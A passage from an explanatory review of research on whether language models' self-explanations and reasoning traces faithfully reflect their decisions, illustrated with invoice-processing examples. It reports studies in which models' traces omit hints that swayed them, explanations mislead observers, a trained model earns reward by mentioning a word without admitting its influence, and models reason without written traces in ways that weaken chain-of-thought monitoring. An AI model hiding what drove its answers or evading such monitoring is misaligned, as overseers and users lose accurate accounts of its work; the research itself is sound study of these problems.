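Deletion also has the problem of unusual inputs. *Landmark Explanation*, which describes another adaptation of LIME to record pairs, warns that removing random words can leave empty or incoherent records, which can bias the explanations. A model may answer "no" whenever a supplier's name is missing, regardless of what it relied on when the name was there. In several datasets, CERTA's area was 0.00, so the model had practically stopped finding correct matches after the first removal. The removed field may have been decisive, or the model may have rejected the match because the record was incomplete.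 Replacing the name with another supplier's, and separately with a different spelling of the same name, would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

F1 also leaves out correct "no" answers. If the model correctly judges that two records belong to different suppliers, removing fields from them affects F1 only if the answer becomes "yes". Barlaug notes that most pairs in a real register do not match, so F1 provides little information about the explanations for "no", the most common answer.

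The published results for the perturbation methods also contain duplicates. Llama's figures for fields and words are the same, and Claude's figures for fields equal those of ChatGPT-5 for words. Only two sets are free of this problem:

| | Own explanations | LEMON | CERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5, fields | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, words | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

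The perturbation methods are clearly ahead in both. Their results on FakER were weaker than their averages, with LEMON scoring 0.35 for ChatGPT-5's fields and CERTA scoring 0.14 (lower is better). The model's own scores were worse there, at 0.61 to 0.69, which is a reason for caution about using self-explanations for long forms.

Teofili and colleagues do not report the area for fields removed in random order. That baseline would show whether an area of 0.2 is better than guessing which fields mattered.

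Faithful scores are also not always useful to the person reading them. In *Explaining Entity Matching Models with CREW*, Benassi, Contalbo and colleagues criticise LIME, LEMON and CERTA for focusing on fidelity to the model and producing explanations that are hard to interpret. One tested counterfactual, such as "with this VAT number in the register, the records would have matched", is more useful to a clerk than twenty scores.

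### ELLMER: using self-explanations to shorten the search

Teofili and colleagues propose ELLMER, a method that uses the model's own scores to guess which fields to test. It collects scores with all three prompts, takes the highest-scoring fields from each response and keeps those that appear most often. CERTA, LEMON or MINUN then tests changes to these fields only.

Suppose a supplier record has six fields and ELLMER keeps half of them:

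| Prompt | Three highest-scoring fields |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | Name, VAT number, city |
| With reasoning steps | VAT number, city, telephone |
| With ten examples | Name, VAT number, street |

The VAT number appears three times, and the name and city twice each, so these three fields are selected. This reduces the number of possible combinations of changed fields from 63, for all six fields, to seven. When working with single words instead of fields, ELLMER starts with five. If the total score of the selected fields or words is below 0.5, it adds more until the total reaches 0.5 or none are left.

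According to the results section, ELLMER needed roughly 10 to 100 times fewer tokens than the full perturbation methods, but the abstract gives a figure of only up to about 10 times fewer. ELLMER lost little faithfulness in the two sets of results without duplicates. With CERTA, the area stayed at 0.03 for ChatGPT-5's fields and rose from 0.03 to 0.05 for Claude's words. With LEMON, it rose from 0.08 to 0.09 for ChatGPT-5's fields and from 0.06 to 0.09 for Claude's words.

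This suggests that self-explanations contain useful information even when their exact ranking of fields is unreliable. A model may put the city above the VAT number when the VAT number mattered more, but ELLMER only needs both to be on the list. The model's contribution is still uncertain, because a list with half the fields will often include an influential one by chance. Comparing these results with CERTA runs on randomly chosen lists of the same length would measure that contribution.

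ELLMER cannot find an influence that the model leaves out under all three prompts. Suppose the model never matches suppliers from a certain country, but always gives high scores to the name, the VAT number and the city. Changing those three fields might still flip some answers, and the explanation would then pass the validity test without mentioning the country. A buyer who uses ELLMER for everyday explanations could run CERTA on all the fields for a small sample of pairs each month and count how often ELLMER's list omitted the most influential field.

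## Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

The removal tests for record matching show which fields affected answers the model had already given. Someone who relies on a pipeline also wants to know what it will do with the next document. If an explanation credits the label "Total due" but the model actually takes the last amount on the page, the explanation would mislead a clerk about how the model will process the next invoice. If predictions based on a model's explanations are usually correct, the explanations contain information about how it decides.

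Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. An explanation can help even when the rule it describes is not sensible. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That is a poor policy, but an accurate account of it would let an observer predict which harmless requests the model will refuse.

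### Predictions with and without the explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They turned seven datasets into short descriptions, each with a question with two possible answers. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and which group a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Eighteen models from five families answered the questions and explained their answers.

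The researchers paired each question with a slightly different one, for a total of 7,000 pairs. In six datasets, the second question used another real record that differed in at most two features, such as a patient with the same symptoms but a different age. For the crash dilemmas, they generated the pairs.

Five language models acted as observers. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and predicted how the model would answer the altered one. It then made the prediction again with the model's explanation in view. The measure is normalized simulatability gain:

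gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The division matters because an observer who is already right 95% of the time can improve by only five points. For GPT-5.2, the observers were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them:

gain = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.35

The explanations therefore reduced the number of errors the observers made by about a third. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the observers predicted better without the explanation.

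All 18 models had positive average gains, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Gains increased with size among small models but not among the commercial ones, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28% and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34%. Gains also varied widely between subjects. The gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the crash dilemmas, where all the Gemma models had negative gains, including −30% for Gemma 3 12B.

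The gain also depends on the observer. The last column below applies the formula to the accuracies that Mayne and colleagues published.

| Observer | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

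The explanations helped least for the two observers that predicted best without them, and they might help today's models even less. The observers also shared a bias toward predicting that the model's answer would change. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation, and in 12% to 20% with it. They may have treated any difference between the questions as a reason for the answer to change. An explanation could correct this just by making the original answer look well founded, whether or not it described the model's criteria.

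### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the commercial models. The definition doesn't require any observer to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these cases may simply have been hard to predict.

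Other explanations clearly fail to predict what the model will do. In one crash dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, which fits a preference for sparing women better than it fits the stated principle. The explanation gave readers no hint of such a preference.

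In the income questions, changes to a person's education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while changes to race, sex or age made no difference on average. That is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that models systematically hide discrimination, but an average can't rule out the individual cases that auditors most need to find. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of its explanation, then changed its prediction when those two features changed.

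### Does the model know something an outsider doesn't?

If any sensible explanation helped observers equally, the gains would be little evidence of self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
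| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. But the other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so an unrelated model could have written most of what the observers learned, such as which symptoms usually point to heart disease.

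One example shows where the remaining few points can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. In the altered case, the employee had more education and had stayed longer, and GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five observers predicted this change when given GPT-5.2's own explanation, but none did when given Claude's.

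This is good evidence that explanations carry some information specific to the model that wrote them. Mayne and colleagues also conclude that this information cannot be derived from the model's inputs and outputs, but their experiment does not establish that, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had never studied the model they stood in for. Someone who had read a few hundred of GPT-5.2's decisions might also have noticed that it weighs time at the company heavily. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a similar point about a related experiment, in which a model had an advantage over an observer limited to a single exchange, but not over one who could sample its choices repeatedly.

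Mayne and colleagues randomized whether a model wrote its answer or its explanation first. When the explanation came first, it may have shaped the answer. This is another possible reason for the two to agree, and it doesn't require the model to introspect.

A stricter test gives an outside model the same evidence as the model being predicted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples to predict how changes to a prompt would affect Qwen's behaviour. They then repeated the experiment with Llama's behaviour as the target. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Both models are small, and other experiments have found that models can have an advantage in predicting themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that this privileged access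 is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

For a buyer, this dispute matters less than whether a model's stated reason helps predict its next decision. That determines whether the reason is useful, regardless of whether it came from self-knowledge.

### Open-ended tasks are harder

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether self-explanations help with prediction outside tidy records. Their software searched a model's replies to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 replies. After the software renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

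Five observers, from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help them. After the researchers trained the two models on the results of such investigations, the new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

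The two studies are compatible. Mayne and colleagues' questions have two possible answers and about a dozen features, and an explanation can name the few that matter. Karvonen and colleagues chose surprising behaviour in long prompts with many possible causes. Their observers also saw the model's full reply, which may already have contained the information an explanation would have added. When Mayne and colleagues tried their measure on short stories about social stereotypes, the gains for two models fell to 9% and 3%, although the subject may explain part of the drop.

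A pay-or-query decision on a ten-field record resembles the favourable case, while judging whether a 60-page contract allows a price increase is closer to the unfavourable one.

Using language models as observers creates a further problem, because they can work out an answer without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. The classifier had got half the test cases wrong, so an observer that always chose the correct label would score 0.5. Observers with no information about the classifier scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which means they repeated many of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. The observers were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, but the problem is relevant to any test in which a language model stands in for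 a clerk, who may find a model's mistakes much more surprising than another model would.

### The case for judging explanations by their use

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. It is a position paper with no experiments, and it does not address simulatability. But its three objections concern tests that change an input and compare the outputs, so they are also relevant to the measures in this section.

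A language model can give different answers to the same input, so if a decision changes after an edit, the edit may not be the cause. This is a sound objection to tests that run each input once, as Mayne and colleagues' main experiment did. They also measured the effect of this randomness by running two models repeatedly and calculating the gain for an ideal observer who always knew the most likely answer. That gain was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were 36% and 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

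Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that models react to trivial changes. Removing a comma can alter an answer, and so can asking for an explanation. A test that compares "similar" inputs may then measure sensitivity to wording instead of the factor it was meant to test. Testers can control for this by also making edits that should not matter, such as adding a space or changing the date format. If these edits change 8% of decisions and changing the factor changes 10%, there is little evidence that the factor has an influence. The sensitivity is also a finding in its own right, because if a comma decides whether an invoice gets paid, an explanation that mentions only the amount is unfaithful.

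Their remaining objection is that deleting or altering text is unreliable, because a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, or may react to the strangeness of the altered text. The concern about strange text is convincing and applies to the removal tests for record matching, though Mayne and colleagues largely avoid it by comparing real records. The concern about learned knowledge is weaker. If an explanation attributes the answer to a phrase, and the answer stays the same when that phrase is deleted, there is legitimate reason to doubt the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that such a result can be evidence of unfaithfulness.

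They propose judging explanations by actionability instead, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument that a person can evaluate. This works when the reader acts on the document. If the model flags an invoice because the VAT doesn't match the net amount, a clerk can redo the sum, and it doesn't matter whether the mismatch was the model's real reason.

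It works less well when the reader acts on the model's behaviour. In the earlier example of an invoice held back over its seven-day payment terms, a supplier who changed the terms would gain nothing if the model had really reacted to the unfamiliar name. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept this dependence, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Actionability therefore cannot replace tests of faithfulness. For advice to suppliers, the proportion of invoices that pass after the supplier has fixed the stated problem can measure both.

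### Training a model to mention what changed its decision

A company that can test explanations can also use the results to train a model. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for mentioning a factor if and only if it had changed the model's decision.

One study inserted text into questions and compared a model's answers with and without it. For each question, influence is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't, and mention is 1 if the explanation refers to the inserted text and 0 if it doesn't. The study measured faithfulness as the correlation between influence and mention across many questions.

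Take 100 insertions, of which 20 changed the decision:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Did not change it | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

For a table like this, the correlation multiplies the two counts where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

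correlation = (15 × 40 − 5 × 40) / √(20 × 80 × 55 × 45) = 400 / 1,990 ≈ 0.20

The model mentioned 75% of the 20 influential insertions, but it also mentioned half of the insertions that made no difference. A mention is therefore weak evidence that an insertion influenced the output, which a test of only the influential insertions would not show.

The correlation can only be calculated over many cases, so it cannot be used directly to reward a single explanation. Cheah and colleagues instead gave an explanation a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. On the 100 cases above, a model could get 80 points by never mentioning an insertion. They therefore used equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions, so that this strategy would score no better than guessing. For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations of a decision it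 had already made, and the training made the better-rewarded ones more likely.

They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two kinds of insertion. One was a random word, such as "secretly", and the other was a hint about the answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table shows the correlations on new questions from the two training datasets and on two datasets with different tasks.

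| Insertion | Model | Familiar tasks, before → after | New tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Hint | Llama | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Hint | Qwen | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The improvement was large on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it persisted for hints, especially with Qwen, but almost disappeared for random words. Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer to new datasets as consistent, but their own figures don't support this. Hints follow a small set of templates, so a model can learn to look for phrases like "my teacher". A random word can be anything, and so can the invoice detail that changes a decision.

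Training on one kind of insertion also transferred weakly to the other. The text reports a correlation of 0.178 for Llama after training on random words and testing on hints, and cites this as a sign that the model had learned a general rule about disclosure. But the results table gives 0.178 for training on hints and testing on random words. For the direction described in the text, the table gives 0.057, barely above the 0.038 before training.

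Training also made the explanations shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion, probably because a short text has fewer chances to mention the wrong thing. A reviewer could lose useful context as a result. The models did not learn to copy long stretches of the question to ensure a match.

However, an explanation can earn the reward by mentioning a word without admitting that it influenced the answer. In one example, the word "tutorially" in an answer option changed Llama's choice. After training, the explanation included the phrase "organized in a tutorially fashion" while discussing the options. The software gave this the full reward, although nothing in the explanation indicated that the word had changed the answer. The software could also err in the other direction, because it missed synonyms.

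Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions were influential before training began, but training can change a model's decisions. Some of the gain may therefore come from decisions shifting towards the old labels. They did not measure this shift, or whether the models became worse at the tasks. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) provides some evidence against this concern, because after a similar kind of training, models described their changed behaviour better than the outdated labels did. Karvonen and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by penalising changes in ordinary replies, which kept the model's behaviour almost the same while it learned to answer questions about itself.

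Good results on planted hints may not carry over to ordinary documents. Karvonen and colleagues cite a different training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only two on general questions.

### Measuring this on a company's own documents

Both measures need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a company can apply them to a rented model. To measure the predictive gain, a buyer could take a few hundred past invoices with the model's decisions and reasons, and pair each with a real invoice that differs in one or two fields. Accounting staff would predict the model's decision on the second invoice, but only half of them would see its reason for the first decision. Using people avoids the shortcut that Poché and colleagues found.

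The choice of pairs affects the result. If both invoices receive the same decision in 90 of 100 pairs, someone who always predicts "no change" is right 90% of the time, and explanations can improve little on that. The sample should therefore contain about as many changed decisions as unchanged ones. For contracts, which rarely have such close matches, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version that keeps the text fixed and changes the question. An observer would read the model's explanation of why a contract allows price increases, then predict its answer on whether a 10% increase is allowed.

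The correlation between influence and mention is useful to a buyer who suspects that particular factors might affect decisions. The buyer lists these factors, such as payment terms, the supplier's country, an unfamiliar name or an old balance, and changes one at a time. Because answers vary between runs, the buyer should run each version perhaps ten times. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as influential if it changed the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as harmless if it changed it by 15 or less, and they left out edits in between.

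A person should judge whether the written reason presents the factor as a cause, because matching words would repeat the "tutorially" mistake. The results are most useful when reported separately for each factor. If the supplier's country changed 12 decisions but none of the reasons mentioned it, the buyer has found a serious problem that a good overall correlation could hide.

The sample must also be large enough. With 100 cases, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.38, so the reasons might carry no information. With 400 cases, the interval is about 0.10 to 0.29. The buyer should also report how often the explanations mention influential factors and how often they mention the others, because the correlation depends on the share of tested factors that were influential. If those rates stayed at 75% and 50% but half of the tested factors were influential, the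 correlation would rise from 0.20 to 0.26.

An investigation with 5 to 15 experiments cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1 to $2, and less than a tenth of that when a cheaper model ran it. For extracted values, a buyer can test the stated rule without observers by changing the layout of a hundred invoices and counting how often the rule predicts the output.

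## Do written reasoning steps show how the answer was reached?

Reasoning models write a trace of intermediate steps, often thousands of words long, before they answer. Unlike an explanation added afterwards, these steps could have influenced the answer. But the trace may omit whatever decided the answer, so a reviewer may not be able to use it to follow how the model got from the page to the value. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a suggestion to the prompt and, when the answer changes, checking whether the trace mentions the suggestion.

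### Anthropic's hint experiment

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the hint makes a model switch to that option, a faithful reasoning trace should mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude's traces mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed trace is not necessarily complete.

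In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggesting an answer to a model could sway its response even when the model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered models' reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewards a model for its answers. Where this training made a model use hints more often, its traces still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A company that trains an extraction model by rewarding correct totals could have the same problem, because the reward does not depend on what the trace contains.

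### The same test on twelve open models

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions with four options, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, picked at random. Young counted an answer as influenced if the model switched to that option after the hint. The score is:

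faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Suppose a model chooses the hinted option on 100 questions, but had already chosen it on 10 of them without the hint. The other 90 answers count as influenced. If the reasoning traces for 60 of those 90 acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgment rate is 67%.

Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every trace. In the second, software searched the traces for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three other models judged those that contained none.

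| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Data attached to the question lists C as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
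| Someone obtained the answer C without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong option to first place without adding any text. It influenced only 186 answers, and Young left it out of this comparison.

According to Claude, the traces acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

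Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, such as a professor's opinion or their own earlier answer. Claude's judgements support this, but by the keyword search, models acknowledged the professor more often than any other hint. This is probably because the search counted any mention of a hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A trace might note the professor's view and then give an unrelated argument for the same option. The search would count that as an acknowledgement, just as Cheah and colleagues' software scored an explanation higher for containing the word "tutorially".

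Another weakness of the panel's judgements is that its members saw only the first 4,000 characters of a trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3-7B-Think's traces had a median length of 3,818 tokens, so the panel would have missed most of a typical one.

The wording of hints also affects how often a model acknowledges them. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the one about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information. Young also gives a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model as potential reasons for the difference. A buyer therefore can't assume that either percentage would hold when DeepSeek-R1 processes invoices.

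Young's calculation doesn't account for answers that switch to the hinted option by chance. Any change to a prompt can push an uncertain model towards another option, which will sometimes be the hinted one. Suppose that after a hint, 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 20 switch to the two remaining options, an average of 10 each. About 10 of the 100 probably switched by chance, so the hint had no influence on them that their reasoning traces should have mentioned.

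A model with a high faithfulness rate can still have frequent hidden influences if hints often change its answers. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of influential hints, far more than Seed-1.6-Flash, but hints changed its answer in 44.6% of runs on average, compared with 22.4% for Seed-1.6-Flash. Multiplying each model's influence rate by the share of influential hints it didn't acknowledge gives a hidden influence in roughly 14% of runs for both. Someone choosing between them would need to know both how often hints change each model's answers and how often the model acknowledges those hints.

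### When a file name suggests the total

A document pipeline can give a model hints by accident. Suppose someone saves the sample invoice as "invoice_1910.00.pdf", using the old balance by mistake, and the pipeline includes the file name in the prompt. The model returns 1910.00, and its trace cites only the table of charges. When the buyer renames the file "scan.pdf" and runs the model again, the model returns 1190.00. An earlier system could have the same effect by entering 1910.00 in the total_due field.

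An engineer who believed the trace would probably look for a problem with how the model reads tables, and the real error would happen again with the next badly named file.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested seven kinds of hint, and its percentages correspond to 110 responses for each kind. The hints most like a file name were those in data attached to the question. Models acknowledged these hints in their reasoning in 44 of the 110 responses and followed them in 17. When asked afterwards, they confirmed having seen the hint in 100.

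These figures are weaker evidence of concealment than they seem. All 17 responses that followed the hint could be among the 44 that acknowledged it. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please the user, 50 responses followed the hint and 48 acknowledged it, so the totals prove hidden influence for only two responses, though the paper treats it as systematic. A table of influence against mention, like the one for Cheah and colleagues' experiment, would show how many responses followed a hint without acknowledging it. Models may also have confirmed seeing a hint only because it was still in the conversation when the researchers asked.

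Hint experiments usually plant wrong answers, whereas most file names in an accounts office are probably right. A correct file name can influence a model without changing the total, so comparing outputs would not reveal the influence, and traces may not either. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If extraction models behave similarly, a buyer could see hundreds of correct totals and sensible traces without learning that the model relied on file names.

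To test whether file names affect the totals, the buyer could run a few hundred invoices twice, first with neutral file names and then with names containing a wrong amount, and count how many totals change to that amount. In most pipelines, it is simpler to leave the file name out of the prompt. The buyer could also withhold any existing value until the model has returned its own, then use ordinary code to compare the two.

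### The order of the answer and the reason

In structured output, as in ChatGPT's answers about the humanities grants, a reason can influence the answer only if the model writes the reason before the answer. Even then, the answer may already be determined before the model writes the reason.

In experiments, written reasoning steps sometimes show how the answer was reached and sometimes don't. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting false steps into models' reasoning, such as an argument against naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. As the title indicates, the inserted steps affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this when they later explained their answers.

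In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), by contrast, reasoning failed to correct a bias. The study tested how four models evaluated sources, with and without a reasoning trace. Their evaluations depended on whether a source's methods sounded rigorous but were largely unaffected by whether its statistics were possible. On the study's index, sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of those with valid ones, whether or not the models reasoned first. Reasoning did change some other scores, including one of Qwen's by 0.14.

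A buyer can measure the effect of field order by running the same invoices with total_due first and with reason first. Running one of the orders twice shows how much the answers vary anyway. If 4% of values differ between two runs in the same order and 5% differ between the two orders, there is little sign that writing the reason first affects the amounts. A larger difference between the orders would show that the order matters, but not that any particular reason reflects how the model reached its answer.

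The saved record may not keep the fields in the order the model wrote them. Some software sorts them alphabetically, which would put `reason` before `total_due` even if the model wrote the amount first. The pipeline should therefore also keep the original output.

Reasoning models write a trace before any of the record, so the model may have worked out the amount there even if total_due is the first field in the record. The reason field could then be an accurate summary of those earlier steps, or it could be a new justification. Comparing the field with the trace would show whether the two agree, but not whether the trace was complete.

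A pipeline can avoid some of this uncertainty in calculations. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program and ordinary software runs it. On the sample invoice, the model could extract the net amount and the VAT and write an instruction to add them. The software would get 1,190.00 by running that instruction, so the instruction would faithfully explain the sum, but not why the model chose those two amounts from the page.

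### What the customer can read

A customer can use a trace only if the provider returns it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the original trace and showed users a summary written by a model. A buyer should check whether a rented model returns the trace, a summary or neither, because a summary can omit the one sentence that mentions a file name.

The reasoning trace often reveals influences that the final answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers from 12 open models, all of them influenced by hints. The hint was acknowledged only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so.

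Young found a similar gap and suggests that models recognise a hint's influence but suppress it in their answers. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the prompts told models to select exactly one option, and a reply that gives only the option leaves out all reasons. Very short answers would also explain why OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned hints in 93% of its traces but none of its answers. Asking for a full explanation in the answer would help to distinguish suppression from brevity.

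### When a task is too hard to do without writing

A trace can still help a reviewer notice a problem, even if it is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading traces is a promising way to notice when a model intends to misbehave, although it will miss some cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* similarly describes it as potentially far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. For example, if a trace mentions a file name, a reviewer has a good reason to rename the file and run the model again, even if the rest of the trace is unreliable. However, the file name may have had an effect even if the trace doesn't mention it.

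Reasoning traces are stronger evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model can't solve the problem without writing down intermediate results, because some of the information behind the answer then has to pass through the text. A person can check those results and find where the work went wrong.

Models are becoming able to do more without writing out any steps, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

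OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models solve problems without a written trace and how well they can control what a trace contains. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training, meaning they predicted text better, did better without a trace. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved performance without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for how easily a person or program can monitor a model, but conclude that monitoring through traces will become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a writer using the name draganover collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

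Adding 1,000.00 and 190.00 takes a person a few seconds, so a current model doesn't need to write the sum down. If its trace contains the sum anyway, the model may have written it after settling on the total. Working out the rent due under a lease with several amendments is more likely to require written steps. But the 40-minute figure comes from mathematics problems and may not apply to contracts.

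If its model allows reasoning to be switched off, a company can test on its own documents whether the answers depend on the written steps. If the model gets 90% of leases right with written reasoning and 40% without it, writing the steps seems to have made the difference for at least half of the leases. If the figures are 90% and 88%, there is little reason to assume that the answers depended on the steps.

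Written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model might have to write down each year's rent to keep track of a long calculation, yet leave out that it took the starting rent from the file name instead of the lease. The final amount would then be wrong even though every later step was correct.

A company that runs its own model can also edit the trace, as Lanham and colleagues did. For example, if the trace gives the second year's rent as 12,000, an engineer can change it to 13,000 and let the model continue from there. If the final amount doesn't change to match, the model either didn't use that step or corrected the error, and reading the continuation may show which.

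### Comparing a stated method with the internal computation

Another test compares a model's account with its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They first built a substitute for parts of the model out of features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can often link to a concept, such as "a number ending in 6". They then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer. Because the substitute only approximates the original model, they checked parts of the graph by suppressing features in the original and seeing whether the output changed as expected.

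The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries to the next column. This description is convincing and arithmetically correct, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers found.

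This result concerns an explanation the model gave after answering. If a model writes out the school method step by step before it answers, the final digits may depend on the carried 1 in the text. The trace would then be a faithful record of the steps, although the model might still use other internal methods to produce each one. A clerk checking an invoice rarely needs to know those methods, since repeating the sum is enough to find an error.

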